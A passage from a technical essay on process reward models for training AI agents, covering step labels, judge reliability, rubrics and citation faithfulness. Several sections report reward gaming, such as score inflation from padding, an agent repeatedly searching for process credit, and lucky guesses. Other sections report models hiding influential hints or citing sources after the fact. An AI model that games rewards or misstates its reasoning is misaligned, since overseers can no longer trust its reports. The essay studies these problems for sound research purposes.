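Some training environments have no real log. *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward* (2026) uses a language model to infer the state of the tools after each part of a conversation. Human annotators judged 92 percent of the inferred intermediate states correct, so even a perfect rule would be applied to a wrong state about one time in twelve.

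The compute needed for a judge grows quickly. With 1,000 tasks, 16 attempts per task and 20 steps per attempt, scoring every step takes 320,000 calls, and each call includes the earlier steps again. A PRM can avoid most of this computation. Zhang and colleagues replaced the part of a language model that predicts the next token with one that outputs a number, and trained it on the last token of every step. The model can then score all 20 steps in one pass through the trajectory.

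### Where the labels come from

A PRM is trained on labelled steps. For the best-known early set, Lightman and colleagues had people label the steps in 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. They preferred to show labellers wrong solutions that the current PRM scored highly, because a PRM learns little from obvious mistakes.

Labellers also need a convention for what counts as a fault. *LeanPRM* marks the first step that lacks a justification, even if the step is true. ProcessBench is a benchmark on which a model must find the first wrong step in a mathematical solution or confirm that there is none. It counts a missing justification as a fault only if it affects the solution's validity. Over three checkpoints from one training run, the number of times the *LeanPRM* verifier flagged a step too early by ProcessBench's standard rose from 158 to 379. *LeanPRM* suggests that the difference in convention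 is the main cause but has not tested this. The stricter convention is the right one for "evidence before conclusions", because that norm forbids even a true conclusion if it lacks evidence.

A stronger model can replace the human labellers. Kim and colleagues had a 32-billion-parameter model write a reason and a yes-or-no label for each step of 31,728 search trajectories, then trained an 8-billion-parameter process reward model to do the same. They kept the steps after an error, because an agent can recover from a bad search with a better one. Zhang and colleagues discarded every step after the first incorrect one in their Monte Carlo data. Discarding later steps makes sense for a proof, but in customer service it would remove a second unchecked refund, which is a separate violation.

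In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) asked a model for 16 independent verdicts on each solution and took a majority vote on each step. They then labelled 788 steps themselves without seeing the model's labels. The majority votes matched their labels on 89 percent of steps, compared with 76 percent for single verdicts.

In the same study, giving the judge a reference answer didn't improve the resulting PRMs. Those trained on its labels scored 66.4 on ProcessBench, slightly below the 67.5 for PRMs trained on the votes. Rahman and colleagues explain that the reference draws the judge's attention to the outcome, so it passes flawed steps if the final answer is right and fails sound ones if it is wrong. In the refund case, a judge told that the newer order was the right one may pass the step where the model guessed it.

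### Monte Carlo labels measure progress

Monte Carlo estimation needs no verdict on the step itself. *Math-Shepherd* (2023) used it to build training data without human labels. Starting from the end of a step, a model completes the solution $K$ times, and a program counts how many completions reach the right answer. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) gives the two usual labels. The soft label is the fraction that succeed:

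$$y_t^{\text{soft}} = \frac{\text{number of continuations with the right answer}}{K}$$

The hard label is 1 if at least one continuation succeeds and 0 if none does.

Take three refund calls and let the model continue eight times from each (the numbers are invented):

| Refund call | Continuations ending in the right refund | Soft label | Hard label | Compliance score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order opened first, details match | 8 of 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
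| Order not opened, guess right | 8 of 8 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Order not opened, guess wrong | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first two calls get the same label because the right customer gets the money either way. If the model guesses correctly in 95 percent of conversations, unchecked refunds get an average label of 0.95. These labels measure progress, and sampling more continuations would make that estimate more precise but still wouldn't measure compliance.

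Sampling adds further errors. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) notes that with few continuations, repeating the procedure can produce a different count. A hard label, which needs only one success, will often mark a weak step as correct. If the model succeeds from a step only 20 percent of the time, the chance of at least one success in eight continuations is still 83 percent ($1 - 0.8^8$). A sound step can also be marked wrong because a weak model fails to finish from it, and *SCAN* (2025) attributes most of the noise to the limits of the model that writes the continuations.

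*Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) reduces the number of continuations needed by using a binary search for the first error. It tests the middle of the solution, then the middle of the half that contains the error, and so on. With eight continuations per test, a 16-step solution needs about 32 continuations instead of 128. The search looks for a point after which no continuation succeeds, so it misses a lucky guess, because continuations from there can still succeed.

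*Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) instead labels most steps by their progress relative to the previous step. A manual check of 450 step labels led to 46 corrections, about 10 percent.

Zhang and colleagues compared PRMs trained on different kinds of labels. Each PRM had to pick the best of eight solutions to a problem and, in a separate test, locate errors on ProcessBench. The ProcessBench F1 score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on solutions with an error and accuracy on solutions without one.

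| Source of labels | Training samples | Accuracy when picking from eight (%) | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| Prompted judge | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| Human labellers | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 |

The order reverses between the two tests. Monte Carlo labels were slightly better for finding a solution with the right answer and much worse for finding the faulty step. The first two rows use the same solutions, so the difference comes from the labels. The human labels cover different solutions, so that comparison is less controlled. None of the three PRMs beat a majority vote among the eight answers, which scored 66.2. About 40 percent of the Monte Carlo samples remained after removing those where the judge disagreed about the error's location. A PRM trained on the remaining samples did about as well on ProcessBench as one trained on all the judge's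 labels.

A developer can also keep the two kinds of label separate. *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (2025) gives each step one label for correctness, from a judge, and another for progress, meaning its chance of leading to the right answer, from continuations. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, cites evidence that correctness and progress can be orthogonal, and that a reward model with a separate output for each did better than one with only the progress output. A developer could also score progress and compliance separately, to distinguish a refund that was right by luck from one the model handled carefully.

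### Training on a yes-or-no label

Let $y_t$ be the label of step $t$ and $r_t$ the PRM's score, a number between 0 and 1. The usual loss is binary cross-entropy:

$$L_t = -\big[\, y_t \log r_t + (1 - y_t) \log (1 - r_t) \,\big]$$

If the PRM scores a step at 0.9 and the label is 1, the loss is 0.11. If the label is 0, the loss is 2.30, so the formula penalizes confident mistakes heavily. When a share $p$ of similar steps has the label 1, the average loss is lowest at $r = p$. With the same formula, the PRM in the refund example would therefore learn to score an unchecked refund at about 0.95 from Monte Carlo labels and at 0 from compliance labels.

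He, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing Process Verification for Large Language Models via Tree-Based Preference Learning*, trained on pairs of alternative steps instead. Their loss is $-\log \sigma(r^+ - r^-)$, where $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $r^+$ and $r^-$ are the scores of the better and worse steps. Small errors in the labels matter less if the ranking is still right. On one model's solutions to grade-school problems, this verifier picked a correct answer 82.8 percent of the time, against 74.9 percent for a verifier trained by the *Math-Shepherd* method. But He and colleagues ranked the steps by Monte Carlo score and kept only pairs whose scores differed by at least 0.375. The careful refund and the lucky one both score 1, so they would never form a pair.

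A PRM can also write a reason before its label. Kim and colleagues trained theirs to do this by adding the loss on the words of the reason to the loss on the label. Written reasons make audits easier. If a search step in the medicines case gets only a score of 0.2, a reviewer has to guess what was wrong. If the PRM also writes "the cited page covers only one of the two medicines", the reviewer can check the page. After reading a hundred such reasons, the developer may find that many flags come from the same misreading of a criterion, and can reword that criterion. The stated reason may still not be what produced the verdict, so an audit should also compare the verdicts with human labels.

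Having a PRM write out its reasons doesn't reliably make it more accurate. Rahman and colleagues' best PRM scored 67.5 on ProcessBench without reasons, and the version with reasons scored 65.7. But the reason-writing PRM worked better as the reward for training a mathematics model, which reached an average accuracy of 47.4 percent with it and 44.1 percent with the other PRM.

### How false flags add up

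Suppose a judge wrongly flags 5 percent of sound steps. That sounds tolerable, but a sound trajectory with 20 steps has to pass 20 checks. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

A rule that fails any trajectory with a flag would therefore reject 64 percent of flawless ones.

Errors are rarely independent. If the judge penalizes a particular writing style, it may flag many steps in one trajectory and none in the next. In the extreme case, where it flags either every step or no step, only 5 percent of sound trajectories get a false flag. In a milder case, the judge flags 32 percent of steps in a tenth of trajectories and 2 percent of steps in the rest. The average rate per step is still 5 percent, and about 40 percent of sound trajectories get at least one false flag.

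The average number of false flags per trajectory is 1 in all these cases, because averages add up whether or not the errors are independent. If the developer subtracts a small penalty for each flag, dependence between errors leaves the average penalty the same but changes which trajectories are penalized. Clustered errors repeatedly affect the same kind of trajectory, so training will push the model away from that style.

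Repeated judging also helps less when the judge's errors are correlated. A majority vote of three independent verdicts would lower the false-flag rate from 5 percent to about 0.7 percent per step, and to about 14 percent per 20-step trajectory. If the judge makes the same mistake every time, voting doesn't help. The *ScalePRM* results suggest that some errors vary between verdicts and others repeat. Single verdicts differed from the human labels on 24 percent of steps. If those had been independent errors with the same chance on every step, a majority of 16 would be wrong only about 1 percent of the time, but the majority verdicts differed from the labels on 11 percent of steps. Some of the remaining differences may be the annotators' mistakes.

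False flags become a larger share of all flags as the model improves. Suppose the judge flags 90 percent of faulty steps and 5 percent of sound ones. If 100 of 1,000 steps are faulty, it flags 90 faulty steps and 45 sound ones, so a third of the flags are wrong. If only 20 are faulty, it flags 18 faulty steps and 49 sound ones, so 73 percent of the flags are wrong.

### How well scorers do on real steps

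Recent measurements of step-level judges range from near-human agreement to little better than chance. Most use Cohen's κ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In *ClawTrack*, a judge and three human annotators scored 50 turns on four dimensions. The judge's κ with the averaged human scores was 0.851, close to the 0.874 among the humans. Agreement was slightly lower on whether the agent had verified its results, because "sufficient verification" is open to interpretation. Of the four dimensions, this one is closest to the question of whether an agent opened an order before refunding it.

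*On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) found much weaker agreement when a judge and one human labelled the behaviour in each of 56 steps. For the four kinds of behaviour with the clearest counts, κ ranged from 0.11 for grounding to 0.43 for retrieval. The gap could be due to the small samples in both studies or the different judges. It could also arise because the *ClawTrack* judge and annotators used the same task-specific rubrics, and more specific criteria leave less room to disagree.

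The rule that combines step verdicts can cause errors too. *iOSWorld* (2026), a test of phone agents, compared a judge given the full sequence of actions with one that examined each screenshot separately. The second agreed less with human graders (κ between 0.51 and 0.61), mainly because it was too lenient. It counted a criterion as met if any screenshot showed evidence of it, so it often accepted partial progress.

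PRM scores can also change when the correctness of the reasoning does not. In *EST-PRM*, Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026) altered 4,687 chains of mathematical reasoning by padding them with extra steps, reordering steps without breaking their dependencies, or adding expressions of confidence. The PRM from Zhang and colleagues' team was the most affected by padding, with a score inflation rate of 47.6 percent. The *Math-Shepherd* PRM was the most sensitive to position, and the correlation between its scores and correctness fell by 0.152. A policy trained against such a scorer may learn to exploit these biases.

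*CoLD* (2025) corrects for length by subtracting an amount proportional to the number of tokens in the step, and uses a second model to estimate the bias towards wordy phrasing. The length penalty is risky when a norm requires extra content. For example, an answer about a child's medicine gets longer when it includes the daily maximum and the warning signs, and the penalty would apply to those sentences too.

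### Rubrics that change during training

A fixed criterion can stop being useful as the model learns. Once an agent always searches, checking whether it searched no longer separates good attempts from bad ones. Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ARCO*, therefore trained the scorer, a rubric model, alongside the policy on questions that take several searches to answer. After each action, the rubric model writes three criteria for that action and scores each from −1 to 1. The step score $s_t$ is the average of the three scores.

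The rubric model first imitates criteria and scores from a stronger model. From then on it has no step labels, only the outcome $R$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Training minimizes

$$\Big(\sum_t s_t - R\Big)^2$$

so that the step scores of an attempt add up to its outcome. A second term keeps the wording of the rubrics close to what the model learned by imitation. Without it, the rubrics could degenerate into meaningless text that happens to yield convenient scores.

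ARCO answered more questions exactly right than every method Tian and colleagues compared it with, on three datasets with two base models each. Its lead over the best alternative ranged from 0.8 percentage points, or four of the 500 test questions in a dataset, to 2.8 points. On one dataset, accuracy fell from 42.8 to 38.0 percent when three fixed criteria replaced the criteria written for each step, and to 39.8 percent when the model predicted scores without writing any rubric. A rubric model with 0.6 billion parameters did as well as one with 4 billion.

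Tian and colleagues also tested whether a rubric concerns the action it scored. They gave another model the rubric and four actions from the same attempt, and asked which action the rubric was for. The model chose correctly 42 to 55 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. The rubrics are related to their actions, but many would fit a neighbouring step equally well.

For a norm of conduct, the training target is the bigger problem. In the paper's example, an agent guesses a university's founding year and happens to be right. Its scores should add up to 1, the same total as for an agent that looked the year up. ARCO's scores are readable, but like other estimates based on outcomes, they will favour guesses that nearly always succeed, regardless of the written criteria. A developer who wants a fixed requirement would have to score it separately from the adaptive criteria.

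### Scoring the finished trajectory

A judge can also score a whole attempt after it ends. Han, Xie and colleagues (2026) did this in *SWE-TRACE* for agents that fix software bugs. They call their scorer a process reward model, but during training it gives one score to the completed trajectory. A separate model writes a rubric for each bug. The criteria cover which files and functions should be relevant, what kind of change to make, whether the agent avoids repeating useless tests, and whether it stays within a reasonable number of steps. The score is a weighted sum over the criteria, with partial credit for each.

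The scorer learned from pairs of trajectories. In some pairs, one trajectory passed the software tests and the other failed. In others, both were plausible and a judge preferred one for its process under the rubric. The resulting scores therefore reflect both progress and conduct. Han and colleagues compared training on test results alone with training that added the rubric score. On 500 real bugs, adding the rubric score raised the share fixed from 36.2 to 38.9 percent for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 61.1 to 63.5 percent for a 30-billion-parameter one. Both models also used about 10 percent fewer tokens per bug. The comparison does not include how often the agents met each criterion.

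Some faults are visible only in the whole attempt. One test run looks reasonable, but a fifth with no change to the code is a waste. Judging each attempt in one call also reduces the 320,000 calls in the earlier example to 16,000. But a single score doesn't show which step was wrong. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, judged every step of 1,000 sampled mathematics solutions. In solutions with a right answer, 18.2 percent of the steps were wrong, and in solutions with a wrong answer, 49.9 percent of the steps were correct. One score for the whole response rewards those wrong steps and penalizes those correct ones.

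Their solution combines the two approaches. The judge reads the full response and, for each rubric item, marks whether the response satisfies it and which numbered step it concerns. On a set of competition problems, this raised the share of attempts with a right answer and no wrong step to 46.7 percent, from 34.5 percent with a single rubric score. The same format would suit the refund example, where the judge can read the whole conversation and then identify the call that came too early.

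## Evidence before conclusions

In the medicines case, the model cited a page that supports its answer but had reached its conclusion before it searched. A scorer that looks only for a citation would miss this. "Evidence before conclusions" combines four demands, and a model can meet some of them while failing others:

| Demand | Question for the grader | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Did the model obtain the evidence? | The tool log |
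| Support | Does the evidence back the claim? | A comparison of the claim with the passage |
| Order | Did the evidence arrive before the model first stated the claim? | The position of each in the trajectory |
| Influence | Would different evidence have led to a different claim? | More runs, with the evidence altered |

A grader can check retrieval, support and order from the trajectory alone, though support and order usually need a judge. Influence depends on what the model would have done if it had read a different page, so a grader can't establish it from the text of a single run.

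A language model computes each token from the text before it, so a page that appears after a statement can't have influenced that statement. But a page appearing first doesn't prove that it influenced the model's conclusion, because the model might have reached the same conclusion whatever the page contained.

Evidence influences a model's conclusion if different evidence would have led to a different one, even when the model keeps its initial view. A pharmacist who looks up a drug combination she already believes is safe is doing her job properly if a warning on the page would have changed her advice. The model can also open its reply with the conclusion for the user's convenience, as long as it has read the reference first.

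### Whether the citations support the claims

Researchers usually measure support with two numbers. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the claim they are attached to. Citation recall is the share of claims needing a source that are supported by the sources cited for them. Suppose eight claims in an answer need a source, five of them have one citation each, and four of those citations support their claims. Precision is 4/5, or 80 percent, and recall is 4/8, or 50 percent. The two need to be read together because a model can raise its precision by citing sources only for its safest claims.

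Current research agents have lower citation recall than citation precision. In *DEEPRUBRIC*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write long reports from sources. On a benchmark of questions about scientific literature, reinforcement learning raised the model's precision from 83.9 to 91.5 percent and its recall from 61.4 to 72.2 percent. OpenAI Deep Research, a commercial agent, scored 77.4 percent for precision and 43.1 percent for recall on the same benchmark. The reward for the smaller model gave a weight of 0.5 to a content rubric, 0.2 to citation quality, 0.2 to format and 0.1 to searching enough, so the improvement can't be attributed to the citation reward alone.

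A judge that checks whether claims are supported needs criteria tied to particular facts. To create such criteria, Zhu and colleagues start from a topic, split it repeatedly into narrower questions, and find documents that answer each one. They then use the resulting tree to write both the training question and its rubric, so that each factual criterion points to documents that support it. Most developers instead write the question first and then ask a language model what a good answer should contain.

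One test of the rubrics used 750 reports, each paired with a copy in which three to five facts had been replaced with plausible errors, such as a wrong year or an added "not". With rubrics built from evidence, the judge scored the original above the corrupted copy in 93.9 percent of pairs and missed 46 corrupted reports. With rubrics written from the question and a search, it scored the original higher in 86.8 percent and missed 99. The test measures how well the judge notices false statements, but it doesn't show how the model came to write the true ones.

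A model can support individual claims with evidence and still leave its conclusion unsupported. For example, the answer to "Which river runs through the birthplace of the chemist who founded this company?" depends on three facts: who founded the company, where that person was born, and which river runs through the town. If the model cites pages for the founder and the river but not for the birthplace, the answer is unsupported even if both citations are accurate.

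Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining the Evidence*, built a reward that catches this gap, which they call citation-aware rubric rewards (CaRR). Before training, a language model breaks each question into single facts with placeholders for the people, places or things the agent has to find. After an attempt, a judge goes through three checks:

1. It looks for the name of each hidden person, place or thing in the final response. A fact counts only if the response names everything that the fact mentions.
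2. It reads what the agent retrieved from the cited pages and decides whether that text fully supports the fact. The judge considers at most 20 cited addresses, so the agent gains nothing by citing everything it saw.
3. A program draws a graph that joins each supported fact to the names in it. Starting from the answer, it follows these links and keeps only the facts it can reach.

The reward is the number of facts kept divided by the number in the question. In the river example, the fact about the river is kept because it contains the answer. The fact about the founder is supported, but the only link between the founder and the town is the missing birthplace, so this fact is dropped and the score is 1/3. Counting all supported facts would give 2/3.

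When Zhang and colleagues removed the link check from the training of a 4-billion-parameter agent, accuracy fell on all four of their search benchmarks, by 2.4 to 6.3 percentage points. They explain that the agent learned to find things that fit isolated facts but had nothing to do with its answer.

In the comparison with outcome reward, the agent supported fewer facts with evidence when only its final answer was rewarded. The questions contained an average of 10.1 facts each. A 30-billion-parameter agent trained only to imitate good searches gave cited, connected support for 4.5 of them on average. After training on outcome reward, it did so for 4.0 and cited fewer pages. After training that added CaRR for correct answers, it did so for 5.2, which still left almost half the facts without a documented link to the answer. In case studies, the outcome-trained agent settled on an answer from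 the last few facts in the question without checking the others. The judge seems fairly reliable here, agreeing with human verdicts on 95.1 percent of 164 facts, although these came from only ten trajectories.

CaRR scores retrieval and support, so an agent could guess the river, look up the founder and the birthplace afterwards, and still earn full marks. Its report would be as useful for verifying the answer as one from an agent that searched first. Guessing first becomes a problem if the agent would have kept its guess even after finding a page that contradicted it.

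### Five criteria groups for a clinical search

*FaithMed* goes further towards scoring the search itself. Its model answers medical exam questions in turns. In each turn it reasons and then either searches a collection of medical texts or gives its answer, and it has to label every retrieved fact it uses with the number of the passage. The criteria follow the five parts of evidence-based medicine, a standard approach to clinical decisions:

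- Ask: turn the case into a precise clinical question.
- Acquire: search for the evidence that would settle it.
- Appraise: judge whether the passages are relevant and what they support.
- Apply: connect the evidence to this patient.
- Assess: review the reasoning and the decision.

Some of the criteria cover situations close to the invented medicines case. Under one, a search fails if the model has already mostly committed to an answer and "the search is only decorative ...". Another, under Appraise, requires each cited claim to match its passage, keep the direction of the relationship, and need no unstated inference. For example, the model can't cite a passage about a disease causing a symptom to support the claim that the symptom causes the disease.

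Clinicians helped design the original 26 yes-or-no criteria, and a statistical procedure then reduced the set. A judge marked 300 medical reasoning trajectories from a stronger model on every criterion. A language model merged any two criteria whose marks had a correlation above 0.70 in either direction, and rewrote any criterion that was not applicable in more than 80 percent of cases. The procedure removed any criterion met more than 95 percent or less than 5 percent of the time. After three rounds, none of these rules applied to the 15 remaining criteria, and a medical expert made the final edits.

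Such criteria do little to separate good attempts from bad ones, but the removal rule can discard important ones. Suppose a hospital requires the model to check for pregnancy before recommending certain drugs, and the model almost never does. The rule would remove that criterion when the hospital needs it most. A criterion that the model always meets is also worth keeping for monitoring, because later training might weaken the behavior.

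The local context determines which criteria apply to a step. The scorer judges the opening step on Ask. A search adds Acquire, retrieved passages from the previous turn add Appraise and Apply, and a final answer adds Assess. If the model searches first and then answers, the scorer judges its first step on Ask and Acquire, and its second on Appraise, Apply and Assess. This prevents the scorer from penalizing a search for not weighing evidence the model hasn't yet retrieved. But if the model answers without searching, the scorer applies only Ask and Assess. A developer who wants to require evidence would have to add a criterion that fails such an answer outright.

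For each criterion, the scorer subtracts the average mark of comparable steps, which are steps from other attempts at the same question with similar evidence in view. It then combines the results into a process advantage, and training uses

$$A_{\text{step}} = A_{\text{outcome}} + 0.05 \, A_{\text{process}}$$

With a weight of 0.05, the process term adds little when some attempts at a question succeed and others fail. In the refund table from the opening section, a successful attempt in a group with one failure had an outcome advantage of 0.58, and a step with a process advantage of 1 would add only 0.05. But when all attempts succeed, or all fail, the outcome advantage is zero, so only the process term remains.

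The researchers trained two small models on four medical benchmarks and tested them on those four and three others. These are the average accuracies in percent:

| Training | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Search by prompting, no further training | 38.6 | 52.5 |
| Outcome reward only | 41.0 | 56.5 |
| Outcome reward and one process score per attempt | 41.5 | 56.8 |
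| Outcome reward and a process score per step | 47.8 | 61.2 |

Step-level scores added 6.8 and 4.7 points to outcome-only training, an average of about 5.8. The paper's abstract also gives this average, but its introduction gives 10.8, which the results don't support. A process score for the whole attempt added almost nothing, probably because it also penalizes a sound early search for a poor final review.

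The change in the larger model's accuracy varied considerably by benchmark. Accuracy on MedCalc-Bench, which tests medical calculations, rose from 39.0 to 56.5 percent, accounting for more than half of the average gain. On MMLU-Pro-Health, a set of health questions that the model had not trained on, accuracy fell from 66.1 to 63.5 percent. Step-level scores also helped less when the models had first imitated a stronger model's searches, adding 1.1 points for the smaller model and 2.1 for the larger one.

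Training changed the model's conduct more than its accuracy. The 4-billion-parameter model's score rose from 30.2 to 53.9 percent for Acquire, from 26.1 to 48.5 for Appraise, and from 9.0 to 19.1 for Assess. Dropping one group of criteria from the smaller model's reward usually lowered the score for that group by 8 or 9 points, which suggests that rewarding the criteria teaches the model the behavior they describe. The trained model still missed about half of the criteria for finding and appraising evidence.

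These scores use the rubrics that the model trained on, and the paper warns that a model may learn to satisfy the criteria while still making unsupported claims. For example, one criterion under Assess requires the model to name a tempting hypothesis, point to the clue that weakens it, and switch to a better one. A model can meet this criterion by inventing a mistake and correcting it, but not by going straight to the right answer. The experiments also cover only written English questions, one family of models and a fixed collection of texts, so the results may not apply to patients with long, messy records.

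### Credit before and after a tool call

A search can fail because the model looks for the wrong thing, or because it finds the right page but misses the sentence it needs. In *Making Every Tool Call Count*, Long, Liu and colleagues (2026) give separate credit for avoiding each failure. Their agent answers questions about images and can crop an image, search with it, or search the web with text.

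Each training question comes with a Necessary Tool-Evidence Path (NTEP), a list of the steps that the answer depends on. Each step has a goal, a tool and the information the model should extract. In one example, a user shows an image from a video game and asks when it came out on the Nintendo Switch. The goal is to find the release date, the tool is a web search, and the information to extract is 19 November 2024. The path does not specify how to word the search.

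A stronger model writes these paths from the agent's own early attempts. If an attempt succeeded, the stronger model keeps only the calls that mattered. If the attempt failed, the stronger model fills in the missing steps, which was necessary for 38 percent of the 7,774 questions in the larger training set. The paths then stay fixed and are never shown to the agent.

During training, a judge gives two verdicts on each call. Before the call, it decides whether the agent's stated intention and its choice of tool fit a goal on the path. Afterwards, it checks whether the agent's next piece of reasoning contains the required information. The process reward for a path with $N$ steps is

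$$R = \frac{0.7\, H_{\text{info}} + 0.3\, H_{\text{goal}} - 0.3\, M - 0.1\, D}{N}$$

Here $H_{\text{info}}$ is the number of required pieces of information that the agent extracted, $H_{\text{goal}}$ is the number of goals it pursued, $M$ is the number of calls that fit no goal, and $D$ is the number of repeated calls for the same goal. Training adds $0.5R$ to the rewards for the answer and the format.

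Take an invented question with two steps: identify the building in a photo, then find the year it opened.

| Attempt | Calculation | Process reward |
|---|---|---|
| Both goals pursued, both facts extracted | (1.4 + 0.6) / 2 | 1.00 |
| The same, after a failed search for the year and a second try | (1.4 + 0.6 − 0.1) / 2 | 0.95 |
| The same as the top row, with one irrelevant call added | (1.4 + 0.6 − 0.3) / 2 | 0.85 |
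| Both goals pursued, but the agent overlooks the year on the page | (0.7 + 0.6) / 2 | 0.65 |

The penalty for repeating a search is small enough that a sensible retry is still worthwhile. A second try subtracts 0.1 from the reward and adds 0.7 if it finds the missing fact, so it raises the expected reward whenever its chance of success is above one in seven.

Although the judge gives its verdicts call by call, the formula adds them up, and every token of the attempt receives the same advantage.

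The most informative experiment removed part of the reward. Long and colleagues trained one agent with credit for pursuing goals, but with no credit for extracting information and no penalty for repetition:

| Reward besides format | Accuracy on search tasks (%) | Accuracy on all tasks (%) | Tool calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 58.02 | 69.63 | 3.11 |
| Answer and goals | 34.58 | 55.49 | 5.36 |
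| Answer and the full process reward | 59.44 | 69.69 | 1.55 |

When the agent received credit only for goals, its process reward rose late in training while its reward for right answers collapsed. On the question about the video game, it found the release date with its first search, then searched eight more times before answering. It had learned to look for evidence but had not been rewarded for using what it found.

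The full reward did no better than answer-only training in overall accuracy, but it halved the number of calls. The comparison is inexact because the answer-only agent trained on 3,859 questions and the other two agents on 7,774. Each result comes from one training run and one evaluation, so a difference of 0.06 points is not meaningful, and the variation in the number of calls between runs is unknown.

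In an audit of 100 cases, humans agreed with the judge 97 percent of the time. The audit covered the judge's scores for final answers and the labels that the researchers used to analyse trajectories, such as whether a call was necessary. It did not cover the verdicts on goals and information that produced the reward during training, so it does not show whether those verdicts are as reliable.

For a norm about evidence, the bigger limitation is that the path lists only what the answer needs, so the agent would lose reward for consulting a second clinical reference that merely confirms the first. The reward therefore measures progress more than compliance. A hospital that wants two independent sources would have to add the second source to the path as a separate goal.

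### Evidence-first text and evidence-first thinking

Order can also refer to the direction of the reasoning. In *abductive* reasoning, a person starts from observations and looks for the explanation that fits them best, as a doctor does with symptoms. The opposite is to assume an explanation and reinterpret the facts to fit it. Salimi, Parnian and colleagues (2026) give an example in *CEDAR-GRPO* from a model they trained only on correct answers. A man gazes into a fountain and walks away whistling, and the model has to choose whether he made a wish on a shooting star or with a penny. It chooses the star and explains that he must have seen it reflected in the water.

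The reward is the average of three scores. Correctness is 0 or 1. Coverage is the share of the observed details that the reasoning addresses. Direction is 1 if the reasoning runs from the evidence to the explanation, 0 if it assumes the explanation and works backwards, and 0.5 if it is mixed. A judge scores coverage and direction from the written reasoning.

Coverage and direction were chosen from seven measures of reasoning, partly because the others were easier to game. A model can raise its density of hedging words, for example, by writing "perhaps" more often. Padding could also inflate the measures that counted explanations considered or changes of mind.

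Training one 7-billion-parameter model on correctness alone raised coverage from 33.1 to 39.1 percent but slightly lowered the average direction score, from 0.21 to 0.16. With the combined reward, direction reached 0.60 and coverage 52.9 percent. Across four models and 11 held-out tasks, average accuracy was 2.7 points higher with the combined reward than with correctness alone. On a 4-billion-parameter model, average accuracy was 52.1 percent with both process scores, about 50.3 with either one alone, and 49.9 with neither.

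Salimi and colleagues acknowledge that these process results are partly circular, because language models judge the reasoning in both training and evaluation. The accuracy gains don't depend on those judgments, and they suggest that asking for evidence-first prose can help a model reach the right answer, at least on short tasks with a fixed set of answers.

A model that writes its evidence before its conclusion may not have reasoned in that order. By the time it writes the first word of its reasoning, it has processed the whole question, and its internal state may already strongly favour one answer. It can then write a tidy argument from the evidence to that answer. The argument would receive a direction score of 1, even though it only justified a choice the model had already made.

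Experiments have shown that written reasons can leave out what decided the answer. For *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions and examined the cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 percent of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 percent. In the rest, the model gave an argument for the answer without mentioning the hint. Both models are well over a year old, so the rates may differ for current ones, but the result shows why a judge can't determine what influenced an answer from the written reasons alone.

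Citations have the same weakness. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Jonas Wallat, Maria Heuss and colleagues distinguish a correct citation, whose source supports the statement, from a faithful one, whose source the model actually used. They call it post-rationalization when a model answers from what it learned in training and then attaches a source that happens to agree. Such citations can have perfect precision because their sources do support the statements. In their experiment, up to 57 percent of citations were unfaithful.

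### Changing the evidence to see whether the conclusion moves

To test directly what influences a model's answer, a researcher can change something the model relies on and run it again. Changing the retrieved page and having the model regenerate everything after it tests whether the evidence affects the answer. Keeping the page but editing the written reasoning before asking for the answer tests whether the reasoning does.

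Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic made the second kind of change in 2023, in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They cut the reasoning short or inserted a mistake, and recorded whether the final answer changed. On some tasks the answer depended heavily on the written reasoning, and on others it depended on it very little. A developer therefore can't test the reasoning on arithmetic problems and assume that the result holds for questions about medicines.

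The simplest change is to remove the evidence. Long and colleagues took away their trained agent's tools and gave it the same 2,317 questions. Accuracy fell from 68.8 to 51.8 percent, so the evidence clearly matters overall. On one set of search questions, accuracy fell from 63.7 to 14.6 percent. On a test of fine visual detail, it fell only from 90.6 to 86.9 percent. With tools, the agent made about one call per question on that test, but most of the resulting image crops confirmed what it could already see.

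Removal alone can't show whether such confirmation is sincere. A model that knows the two medicines are safe should still be able to say so when the reference is offline. To find out whether it would heed a warning, the tester has to supply one. Suppose two models each answer the question many times, with one of three pages in the search result (the numbers are invented):

| Page the search returns | Model A answers "safe" | Model B answers "safe" |
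|---|---|---|
| States that the combination is safe | 98% | 98% |
| Covers an unrelated subject | 60% | 95% |
| Warns against the combination | 4% | 90% |

With the ordinary page, the two models could produce identical trajectories, and every scorer described so far would give them the same score. The difference between the top and bottom rows, a simple measure of influence, is 94 percentage points for model A and 8 for model B. With 50 runs per row, the standard error of model B's difference is about 4.7 points, so the tester couldn't be confident that the warning had any effect on model B.

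The altered page must differ from the original only in what the tester means to change. If the warning is also longer or comes from a less reputable source, the model may be reacting to its length or source instead. A control version that rewords the page without changing its meaning shows how much the answers change for irrelevant reasons.

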